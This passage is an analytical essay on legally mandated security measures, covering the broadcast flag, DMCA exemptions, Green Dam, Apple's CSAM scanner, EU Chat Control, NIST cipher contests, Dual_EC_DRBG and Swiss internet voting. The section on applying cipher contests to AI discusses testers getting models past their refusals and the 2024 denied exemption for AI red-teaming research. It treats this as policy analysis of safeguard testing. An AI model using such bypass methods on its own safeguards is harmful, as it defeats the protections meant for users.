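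The flag was technically much weaker than AACS. Broadcasters would send programmes unencrypted, so a receiver that ignored the flag could record them freely, and the public already owned such receivers. The protection depended almost entirely on the FCC's power over manufacturers.

In May 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC did not have that power, because Congress had let it regulate the transmission of programmes but not what a receiver does with them afterwards. The requirement lapsed about eight weeks before the deadline, so nobody learned how the flag would have fared in use. Clipper's sponsors had also lacked authority from Congress, but they never ordered companies to comply.

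### Research exemptions to the circumvention ban

The DMCA contains permanent exemptions for encryption research and security testing, but conditions limit their use. An encryption researcher, for example, must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is harming lawful uses of a particular class of works, or probably will.

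Security researchers won exemptions slowly through this process. In 2006 the Librarian let them test music CDs whose copy protection created security holes in computers, and in 2010 let them test video games with the same problem. A wider exemption for good-faith security research followed in 2015. It first covered only certain products, such as consumer devices and cars, and later rulemakings broadened it.

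In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of generative AI, including whether it produces biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. They argued that section 1201 stopped them from bypassing safeguards on online platforms, such as account checks. Opponents called the proposal premature and so broad that it could cover Blu-ray players.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It thought that section 1201 did not reach most of the planned research, but that some prompts might count as circumvention. It also accepted researchers' accounts of a "chilling effect". The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. According to the Federal Register, the Register found that the researchers' difficulties came from the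 platforms' control over their own services, so an exemption would not help. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

The Register was right that an exemption would have solved only part of the problem. Companies could still have closed researchers' accounts or sued them over terms of service, which is why some researchers want AI companies to offer safe harbours of their own. But an exemption would have given researchers one less reason to avoid the work, because they would not have had to wonder whether a prompt broke federal law. The Librarian urged Congress to consider the matter.

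The 2024 rule still mentions CSS by name. CSS stopped offering much technical protection 25 years earlier, but the law still protects it, so documentary makers who need to unscramble a DVD for a short clip rely on a temporary exemption.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the renewal requests, so that exemption looks likely to last until 2030. The Office has sorted the contested renewal and the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and will take comments on them until March 22, 2027. New exemptions would start in October 2027.

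## Filters on the user's device: Green Dam and Apple's image scanner

Anyone who owns a computer can take apart a content filter installed on it, just as they can a software disc player. A broken filter can do more harm than a broken player, because it handles so much of what the user types, visits or stores. In 2009 the Chinese government ordered PC makers to supply a crude filter, Green Dam, with every new computer. Apple's 2021 plan to check customers' photographs was voluntary and much better designed. Critics still expected governments to make such scanning compulsory, and within a year the European Commission proposed a law that could do so.

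### Green Dam

The Chinese filter was called Green Dam Youth Escort. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wanted it supplied with every PC sold in the country from July 1, 2009, and presented it as a way to protect children from pornography. The OpenNet Initiative, a research group on internet censorship, reports in *China's Green Dam* that primary and middle schools had to have it running by the end of May. Two companies wrote the program. Li, Chan and colleagues attribute the image filter to Jinhui and the text filter to Dazheng, a spin-off of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

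Jinhui also offered Green Dam as a free download, so outsiders could examine it before the order took effect. *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009) describes its filters. The text filter compared what people typed in other programs with lists of banned words. When it found a match, it closed that program and displayed a warning. The address filter checked each website against lists of blocked and permitted sites. The image filter reportedly looked for large areas of skin colour and made an exception for close-ups of faces.

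Skin colour is a poor test for nudity. Users reported at the time that Green Dam blocked pictures of pigs and of the cartoon cat Garfield but let through nude people with dark skin. Global Voices reported that Chinese volunteers who tested the program together found it had no effect in Firefox, so a teenager could get around it by switching browsers.

Green Dam's developers had scrambled its word lists without a key, so anyone who worked out the method could read them all. Three researchers from the University of Michigan did so and found obscenities but also political phrases, including references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The program therefore did more than protect children from pornography.

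The team found two serious security holes in Green Dam in less than 12 hours of testing. First, the code that checked web addresses set aside a fixed amount of memory, and an overlong address could overflow it, which let any website the user visited take control of the computer. Second, blocklist updates travelled unencrypted, so the maker, or anyone impersonating its server, could use them to install malicious software. The team also found blocklists copied from CyberSitter, an American filter, along with a 2004 CyberSitter news bulletin that the developers had probably included by accident.

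Security holes in an ordinary product endanger the people who chose to install it. Chinese buyers were taking home roughly 40 million PCs a year, so the order would have supplied Green Dam with about 110,000 more computers every day, whether or not the buyers wanted it. Some makers would have put it on a disc that buyers never opened, but an attacker could have used the same malicious web page against every machine that ran it.

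The Michigan team published its report on June 11. Around June 13 the developers replaced the installer without announcing it or changing the version number. They did not send the fix through the program's update system, so it reached only people who downloaded a new copy. The team tested the new version, found another hole of the same kind in just over an hour, and built a demonstration in about five hours. The patch checked the length of each part of a web request but allowed the total to exceed the available memory.

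The developers also sent out new filter lists, which replaced the CyberSitter blocklists with one of more than 6,000 lines. Only five of those lines matched the old blocklists. The new lists also blocked a site that explained how to reset Green Dam's password. Wolchok and colleagues credited the developers with acting quickly, but thought the program needed extensive rewriting, which was unlikely in the 12 days that remained.

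On June 30, hours before the deadline, the ministry postponed the order, saying PC makers needed more time. In August the minister, Li Yizhong, said people buying computers for home use could refuse the program. Schools, internet cafés and other public places would still have to use it.

Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* attributes the delay to the bugs and widespread protests. In late June the US Commerce Secretary and Trade Representative also complained that the order might break World Trade Organization rules, and international business groups objected. openDemocracy counted ten "internet incidents" in China in the first half of 2009, including Green Dam, in which online scepticism about official explanations ended in a defeat for officials.

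The security findings alone were probably not decisive. The ministry kept to its deadline for 19 days after the Michigan report, and the government kept the program in schools, which it would hardly have done if it thought the program too dangerous to use. But the findings helped the other opponents. The copied blocklists exposed PC makers to lawsuits, and CyberSitter's owner told American manufacturers to stop shipping the program. Industry analyst Charles King told eWeek (*Chinese Green Dam Software Blocks Falun Gong and Other Content*) that the flaws gave the government a chance to postpone the plan without admitting failure. The ministry blamed the timetable for the delay, which fits his view.

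### How Apple's scanner worked

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to its iCloud Photos storage service. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, would supply digital fingerprints of known images.

An exact comparison of files would miss most copies, because cropping or resaving a picture changes the file. Apple therefore used a perceptual hash, a fingerprint computed from what a picture looks like. A neural network called NeuralHash first turned each photograph into a long list of numbers. Apple had trained it so that a cropped or recoloured copy produced almost the same list. The system then treated the list as a point in a space with many dimensions, divided that space with a set of planes, and used one bit per plane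 to record which side the point fell on (The Eclectic Light Company, *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM*, 2021). The resulting fingerprint had 96 bits. Caudill (2021) notes that PhotoDNA, an older system, gives an altered copy a similar fingerprint, whereas NeuralHash was designed to give it an identical one, which made encrypted matching simpler.

The iPhone held the NCMEC fingerprints in a disguised form, so neither the phone nor its owner could determine whether a picture matched. With each upload, the phone sent a "safety voucher" containing an encrypted, low-quality copy of the picture. Each voucher for a matching picture also gave Apple's server one share of a key, and the server needed a minimum number of shares to reconstruct the key.

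With a threshold of two, for example, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share could be one point on the line. One point leaves every height possible, but two points determine the line and reveal the key. A higher threshold uses a more complicated curve that takes more points to determine. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the whole protocol as a new variant of private set intersection, a method for finding the items that two parties share without revealing the rest. Apple set the initial threshold at 30 matches, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).

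Once an account passed the threshold, the server could open the matching vouchers. It then compared the low-quality copies with the abuse database again, using an independent perceptual hash. Educated Guesswork, a blog by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, quotes Apple's explanation that this check was meant to reject harmless pictures altered to cause false matches. Only pictures that matched again went to an Apple employee, who would decide whether to report the account.

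### From one photograph to one account

Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. In its tests on 100 million ordinary photographs, it had found three false matches, or about one in 33 million. To calculate the one-in-a-trillion figure, it assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and a photo library larger than any of its customers had.

Let *p* be the chance that a harmless photograph matches and *n* the number of photographs in the account. The expected number of false matches is λ = *np*. If the false matches are independent, the chance of exactly 30 is about

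P ≈ e^(−λ) · λ^30 / 30!

The divisor, 30!, is about 2.7 × 10^32, which is why the results are so small. With *p* at one in a million, and including the small extra chance of more than 30 matches, the figures are:

| Photographs in the account | Expected false matches | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 4 × 10^−84 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1.4 × 10^−33 |
| 5 million | 5 | 2.8 × 10^−14 |
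| 6 million | 6 | 2.6 × 10^−12 |

Apple's claim of a one-in-a-trillion (10^−12) chance of a false flag holds for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photographs. That low rate depends almost entirely on the threshold for the number of matches. If a single match were enough, an account with 20,000 photographs would have about a 2% chance of being falsely flagged, and 20 million out of a billion such accounts would be.

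The weak point in the figure of one in a trillion is its assumption that photographs produce false matches independently. People take bursts of nearly identical shots, and Apple designed NeuralHash to give nearly identical pictures the same fingerprint. Suppose that a library of 20,000 photographs consists of 667 bursts of 30, and that each burst matches or fails to match as a whole. The chance of a false flag is then about 667 in a million, or one in 1,500, unless the system counts similar shots only once. No real library is this extreme, but the example shows how far similar shots could raise the risk. The second hash and the human reviewer would still have protected most of the people falsely flagged.

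The formula also covers only accidental false matches. Within weeks of the announcement, outsiders extracted the network from Apple's software and deliberately produced false matches. Apple replied that the outsiders had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, and that the second check would catch deliberate false matches. The reply was reasonable, since Apple had described that check before the false matches appeared. Apple kept the second hash secret on its own servers and could replace it at any time, so Swire's model would favour the secrecy. But outsiders could not test the second hash, so they had to take Apple's word that it worked.

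Apple had published a detailed description of the cryptography, but Caudill complained that it gave only a minimal definition of NeuralHash. Similarly, the government's experts had reviewed Clipper's cipher, but the flaw was elsewhere.

### Why Apple gave up

Many critics would have objected to Apple's scanner even if it never made a mistake, because the same software could search for political images if somebody changed the list, and the phone's owner would not notice. Apple promised to refuse any government demand to make such a change. It also said it would use only fingerprints that child-protection groups in at least two countries had supplied. That rule makes it harder for one government to add an image secretly, but it does not protect against a law that openly orders Apple to use an official list.

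Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022. In August 2023 its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, gave reasons similar to the critics', including that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. The system never ran on customers' photographs, so nobody knows how accurate the calculations would have been in practice.

### The European Union's proposal

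In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which opponents call Chat Control. It would have let authorities order services to search private messages. As Rudl (2026) notes in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the draft covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can read. A service can search those only by client-side scanning, in which software on the device inspects a message before encrypting it.

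Abelson, Anderson and 12 colleagues had set out the case against this method in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). The group included Blaze, Diffie and Landau, who all took part in the debate over Clipper. The paper argues that client-side scanning is bulk interception carried out on everyone's devices, because it searches people who aren't suspected of anything. Only policy limits what the scanner looks for, because changing the list changes the target. Because the detector is on the device, attackers can study it and learn to evade it and to cause false matches.

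Supporters answer some of these objections. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, believes the technology for matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, addressed the wider argument in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, if its designers paid attention to details such as who controls the list. Supporters also point to the harm of not scanning. In the November 2026 negotiations, Spain's representative said that Spanish civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

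The claim of accuracy is more convincing when a filter looks for known images, which can be matched by fingerprint. To detect new images or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes, a service needs software that guesses from content or behaviour, and this produces more errors. The table below assumes that each filter catches 90% of real abuse images. Its illustrative error rates are one in a million for fingerprints, as Apple assumed, and one in 1,000 for guessing.

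| | Fingerprints, everyone | Guessing, everyone | Guessing, suspects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images scanned | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Real abuse images among them | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| False flags | 1,000 | 1 million | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 0.9% | 90% |

Based on the arithmetic, the supporters have the stronger case on known images, and the critics have the stronger case on new material. The same guessing filter is a hundred times more reliable when police already have grounds for suspicion, because real abuse images are then much more common. Apple's remedy of waiting for 30 matches is little use against grooming, where the aim is to intervene early. The same problem affects the filters that AI companies put on their models.

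Even the fingerprint column may be too favorable. As of December 1, 2026, 594 researchers had signed an open letter calling perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They also warn that attackers could trigger matches against innocent users.

Lawmakers have dropped the most disputed part of the original plan. The European Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in 2023. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, approved a negotiating position that no longer obliged companies to scan all private messages (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*). Since then Parliament and the Council have mostly argued about voluntary scanning, which Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app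 Yubo carry out under a temporary exception to EU privacy law.

That exception lapsed on April 3, 2026, after Parliament refused to extend it. The Council sent the extension back, and on July 9 Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject it again. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) explains that rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of 360, so the vote failed. Members amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council accepted the change. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) also provides for companies to publish the error rates of their scanning technologies. The first reports are due in early 2027 and should give better figures than those assumed above.

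The permanent law is still under negotiation. Parliament wants to limit searches to individual suspects and known material, and to require a judge's approval. At least nine member states want to let companies search everyone's unencrypted messages for known material, new material and grooming. France presented dropping the scanning of encrypted content as a concession to Parliament, and in June the negotiators provisionally agreed to exclude it.

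Even that agreement now looks uncertain. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the Council. The proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then introduce client-side scanning voluntarily. The negotiators hope to finish on December 8, 2026. If they fail, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, remain in force until April 3, 2028.

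## Government cipher standards chosen by open competition

In January 1997, three years after it adopted the Clipper standard, which used the secret Skipjack cipher, NIST announced a public contest for a new cipher. The winner would protect the government's sensitive but unclassified data, and federal agencies would have to use it or another approved cipher. Anyone in the world could enter a design or attack one, so the designs faced hostile scrutiny before the mandate took effect.

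NIST has since used the same approach to choose post-quantum cryptographic algorithms. These run on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum computers, which could one day break the RSA and elliptic-curve methods that protect most of the internet.

A cipher is easier to mandate than copy protection or a content filter because its users want it to work. But they also have to trust it, and after the Clipper chip, many people outside government would not trust a cipher they could not inspect.

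### How the contests work

NIST first publishes its criteria and takes comments on them. For the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), it asked for a cipher with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and ranked security above cost and convenience. Entrants had to supply a complete specification, working code, the reasons for their design and their own analysis of known attacks.

According to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000), NIST accepted 15 candidate ciphers in 1998 and asked researchers to help analyse them. Researchers then attacked the ciphers publicly over 21 months and three conferences. Cryptographers had good reasons to take part, since publishing a break could build their reputations and many had entered ciphers of their own. When Deutsche Telekom's team presented its cipher, MAGENTA, at the first conference, members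 of the audience found an attack before the meeting was over.

*Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) explains why NIST cut the field to five ciphers in 1999. Nobody found an attack on any of the five, so the final choice also depended on speed and ease of use. In October 2000 NIST announced that it had chosen Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. In its slides, *NIST AES selection and plans*, NIST credits Rijndael with the best "combination of security, performance, efficiency, implementability, and flexibility". NIST took comments on a draft standard for 90 days and published the final version in November 2001.

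The post-quantum contest began with a call for proposals in December 2016 and produced its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences between 2018 and 2025. Designers can fix flaws in their entries between rounds, before anyone depends on the product. NIST also directly invites scrutiny, as when Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged readers of a public mailing list to attack the remaining candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

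Few candidates get through:

| Contest | Accepted | Later rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 15 (1998) | 5 (1999) | Rijndael chosen in 2000 |
| Post-quantum, main contest | 69 (2017) | 26 (2019), 15 (2020) | 4 chosen in 2022, a fifth in 2025 |
| Post-quantum, additional signatures | 40 (2023) | 14 (2024), 9 (2026) | Undecided, 8 remain |

Many of the losers were sound but slow or bulky. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who helped design several entries, counted a candidate as broken if an attack reduced the security of its smallest version below the contest's minimum. By that test, cryptanalysts broke 21 of the 69 during the first round, which lasted about a year, and the designers of five withdrew them. Cryptanalysts broke another 12 over the next five years or so. The annual failure rate therefore dropped from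 about 30% to about 6%, the kind of slow improvement one would expect from Anderson's model.

Bernstein also found that 10 (36%) of the 28 submissions NIST had promoted to the second round (26 after mergers) were later broken, compared with 25% of all 48 submissions that were unbroken at that point. NIST may have chosen badly, but cryptanalysts also concentrate on candidates still in the running, so flaws in the rejected ones are less likely to be found.

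### Rainbow and SIKE

Two candidates failed very late in the contest. One was Rainbow, a signature scheme published in 2005 and one of the last three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM Research, recovered the secret key for the smallest version of its second-round design in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. Rainbow had gone unbroken for 17 years, including more than four in the contest, although an attack by Beullens had weakened it in 2020.

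SIKE was a method for agreeing on encryption keys, based on an idea from 2011. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* records that NIST advanced it to a fourth round of evaluation on July 5, 2022. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. That version was supposed to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which has 3 × 10^38 possible keys.

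The contest worked in both cases, because NIST had not required anyone to use either scheme. Its length mattered. The AES process took four years and ten months from announcement to standard. A post-quantum contest of the same length would have ended in October 2021, before either attack, when Rainbow was a finalist.

A few more years may not always be enough. Castryck and Decru relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the idea behind SIKE. Their attack needed somebody who knew both that area of mathematics and cryptography, and a longer deadline does not guarantee that such a person will turn up.

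Engineers can limit the damage from a late failure by using two algorithms together, so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this when they tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019. NIST also keeps standards based on different mathematics. ML-KEM relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The fifth algorithm, HQC, relies on error-correcting codes. NIST selected it in March 2025, and *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* describes it as the second standard for agreeing on keys, due about two years after selection.

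### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

An attack found by AI removed HAWK from NIST's additional signature contest in July 2026. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, and NIST had promoted it to a third in May. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found an attack much better than those already known in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not a lattice expert.

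HAWK's security depends on hiding the structure of a lattice. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody had found a practical way to do so until the model did. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the security but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The scheme left the contest on July 29, the day after Anthropic published, according to Encryption Consulting.

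NIST had been right to worry about HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions", a concern quoted in a forum thread from May, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. SIKE was broken in a similar way, so AI may be especially good at filling gaps in human reviewers' knowledge. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports that models also found a previously unknown error in the published security proof of KINDI, a candidate from the first post-quantum round.

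The standards chosen by open competition have held up so far. Anthropic's model made the best attack on a version of AES reduced from 10 rounds to 7 200 to 800 times faster. An attacker would still need 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under one key. Collecting them at a trillion per second would take about 1.3 trillion years.

On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against their weakest versions, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). An outside panel of cryptographers found that the work gave conventional computers no new way to attack either algorithm. The panel expected researchers to improve the quantum attack but could not say whether it would ever become practical.

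Some older cryptography is more vulnerable. On December 2 US agencies announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, and said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. Neither announcement names the algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) collects unconfirmed reports that they include an elliptic curve approved by NIST, and notes how little NIST has explained.

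NIST (2026) responded on December 3 by telling organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their replacement of the older standards, and it intends to bring its own timetable forward. Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026) had set out NIST's plan for the change in October. Federal agencies already had to convert their most important systems by 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures.

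NIST never held a contest for RSA or elliptic curves, but that probably doesn't explain the difference. Mathematicians had been studying elliptic-curve cryptography since 1985, far longer than any contest lasts, and if the reports about the curve are right, they had missed what the models found.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST has also approved a published design that may have contained a deliberate back door. Cryptographic software needs unpredictable numbers for its keys. In June 2006 NIST approved four ways to generate them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. The specification did not explain how the NSA had chosen two of the constants.

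Those constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody was known to be able to work back from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

1. It calculates *s*P and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as the new *s*.
2. It calculates *s*Q with the new *s*, and outputs the horizontal coordinate without its first 16 bits.

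Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person could take one block of output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover the point *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

and the horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right, and from then on every number is predictable. For anyone who does not know *d*, the generator looks normal.

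Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this at a conference in August 2007. They said that outsiders could not rule out that someone knew *d*, but they did not accuse anyone of knowing it. The standard let users generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones. RSA Security had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a toolkit that other firms built into their products.

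NIST left the generator in place for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014.

Publication allowed two outsiders to find the danger from the specification alone, 14 months after it came out, but no procedure obliged NIST to answer them. A contest would probably have eliminated the design early. Rival designers would have been glad to point out that it was much slower than its alternatives and that researchers had already found in 2006 that its output was slightly biased.

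The back door endangered even people with nothing to fear from the NSA. Juniper Networks' firewalls used the generator with a different Q. In 2015 the company found unauthorised code in them, and researchers established that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Whoever chose the new Q could have decrypted customers' traffic.

NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review its methods. The panel included Edward Felten, whose team had broken the music industry's watermarks. In July 2014 the panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published principles for developing standards, including openness and technical merit, and it now reviews its cryptographic publications periodically. Its call for post-quantum algorithms required entrants to explain where any constants came from. Federal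 law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, so the reforms depend on NIST having enough staff to evaluate the NSA's advice and being willing to disagree with it.

### How far the model transfers to AI

Much of the procedure used in cipher competitions would suit AI safeguards. A government can publish its criteria, invite rival designs, require designers to justify every constant, and allow time for people to attack the designs before it makes any of them compulsory. Some AI safeguards also contain ordinary cryptography, such as a digital signature on the record of where an image came from, and NIST's standards apply directly to that part.

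It is much harder to tell when an AI safeguard has failed than when a cipher has. A cipher's designers claim that breaking it takes a certain number of operations, and anyone who shows how to break it in fewer has refuted them. Green notes that when an attack runs in a few hours, as the one on HAWK-256 did, the finder can send out the code and let anyone check that it recovers keys. Attacks that exist only on paper take longer to verify. Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves about the AES result, which the model had found in a week, but everyone agreed on what they were checking.

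By comparison, an AI model may be meant to refuse harmful requests. If a tester persuades it to explain how a toxin damages cells, two experts could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguard had failed. A textbook may contain the same explanation, and whether the answer would help a poisoner depends on its detail and on what the poisoner already knows. Requests can also take endless forms, so no list can cover them all.

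Cryptographers can measure a cipher's safety margin by attacking a reduced version, such as 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128. Each extra bit in a well-designed key also doubles the work of trying every key, but nobody has found an equivalent setting for an AI model's refusals.

A contest could still compare refusal systems by giving every tester the same secret set of forbidden tasks and the same number of hours, and having independent experts grade the results. This would show which system was best against those testers, but it would justify much less confidence in the winner than people have in AES, because the next attacker might try something none of the testers had thought of.

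Time is another obstacle. The post-quantum contest took almost eight years to produce a standard, but AI companies replace their models within months. A contest would therefore make more sense for a component that many models share, such as a method of marking generated images, than for one model's safeguards.

Nobody depends on candidate ciphers yet, which also makes it safer to disclose their flaws. Anthropic could publish its attack on HAWK, including the code, without endangering anyone. When AI models found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, the companies and the government withheld even the names of the algorithms, and outside experts had to guess which they were. If critics can test an AI safeguard only after its release, they too must choose between warning the public about a flaw and keeping it from attackers. Testing the safeguard before the mandate avoids much of that problem,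 even if testers can't agree on as precise a definition of failure as cryptographers have.

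## Swiss internet voting: disclosure, examination and bounties required by law

Swiss law requires public testing of whole internet voting systems. NIST can invite the public to attack a cipher before anyone depends on it, but a voting system also includes servers, printers, officials and safes, and its maker keeps changing the software between votes, so Swiss testing starts before the first vote and continues while the system is in use.

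Switzerland's 26 states, called cantons, run the polls. Fifteen of them have passed laws for online voting trials since 2004, and these trials mostly serve citizens living abroad. The Federal Chancellery, the government's staff office, sets the security rules and authorises each trial.

### What the system has to prove

The mandated safeguard is verifiability, meaning that the voting system must produce evidence of an honest count. The Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022) lists three checks: that the system cast each vote as the voter intended, recorded it as cast, and counted it as recorded.

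Individual verifiability lets voters check their own votes. Each voter receives a sheet by post with a different secret code beside every possible answer. When the voter picks an answer online, the servers send back a code, which should match the one printed beside that answer. If malicious software on the voter's computer changes a yes to a no, it can't show the code for yes because it has no access to it. The voter sees the wrong code and can vote on paper instead.

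This works only if voters compare the codes. If a fraction *c* of them do, the chance that nobody notices *k* altered votes is (1 − *c*)^*k*. If one voter in five checks, software that alters 20 votes has about a 1% chance of going unnoticed, and software that alters 50 has about a one in 70,000 chance.

Universal verifiability covers the count. To keep votes secret, several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes and re-encrypt them, so that nobody can match the new list to the old one. A dishonest server could substitute votes during the shuffle, so each server must prove that both lists contain the same votes without revealing who cast which. A simple proof of this kind takes three steps:

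1. The server shuffles the original list again, separately, to make a third list.
2. An auditor tosses a coin and asks the server to show either how the third list matches the original or how it matches the output.
3. If the output contains a substituted vote, at least one of those matches is impossible, so the server fails at least half the time.

Neither answer alone connects the original list to the output. After 40 rounds, each with a fresh third list, a cheating server has at most about one chance in a trillion of passing. The Swiss system uses a more efficient proof that is meant to give the same kind of assurance.

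Haines, Lewis and colleagues point out in *How not to prove your election outcome* that the Swiss rules assume at least one server-side component is honest, while researchers traditionally want universal verifiability to hold even if every server is dishonest. Voters also have to trust the office that prints the code sheets, and their own computers to keep their votes secret.

### The 2019 test

Swiss Post, the national postal company, had supplied four cantons with an online voting system since 2016, using software from the Spanish company Scytl. That system had only individual verifiability. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed a new version with both kinds of verifiability, for up to 100% of voters. The law required Swiss Post to get the new version certified and to publish its source code. The federal government and the cantons also wanted a public intrusion test, in which outsiders attack a copy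 of the system.

Swiss Post released the code on February 7, 2019, to people who registered and accepted a confidentiality agreement. They could not publish a flaw until 45 days after their last communication with the code's owners about it, so a long correspondence could have delayed publication for months. These terms were hard to reconcile with the ordinance then in force, which entitled anyone to examine the code and publish studies of it.

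The intrusion test ran from February 25 to March 24. iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system* reports a prize fund of 150,000 francs, with 30,000 to 50,000 for altering votes undetected. Flaws in the source code did not count, and participants had to report them through a separate channel. The organisers of the music industry's challenge had also defined success more narrowly than a real attacker would.

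About 3,200 people registered, but PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* reports that only 822 asked for voting cards and 80 submitted reports. The organisers confirmed 16 of the 173 reports, all in the lowest category. Nobody got into the ballot box. People who read the code found more flaws, and more serious ones. According to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), they had submitted 84 findings by the end of March, and the company accepted 28, including three critical ones.

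Sarah Jamie Lewis of the Open Privacy Research Society in Canada, Olivier Pereira of UCLouvain in Belgium and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne revealed the critical flaws. In *How Not To Secure An Election*, Lewis (2019) recalls that they decided not to sign any confidentiality agreement and contacted Swiss Post "as a courtesy". They worked from copies of the code circulating online, and agreed a publication timetable with Swiss Post and the Chancellery.

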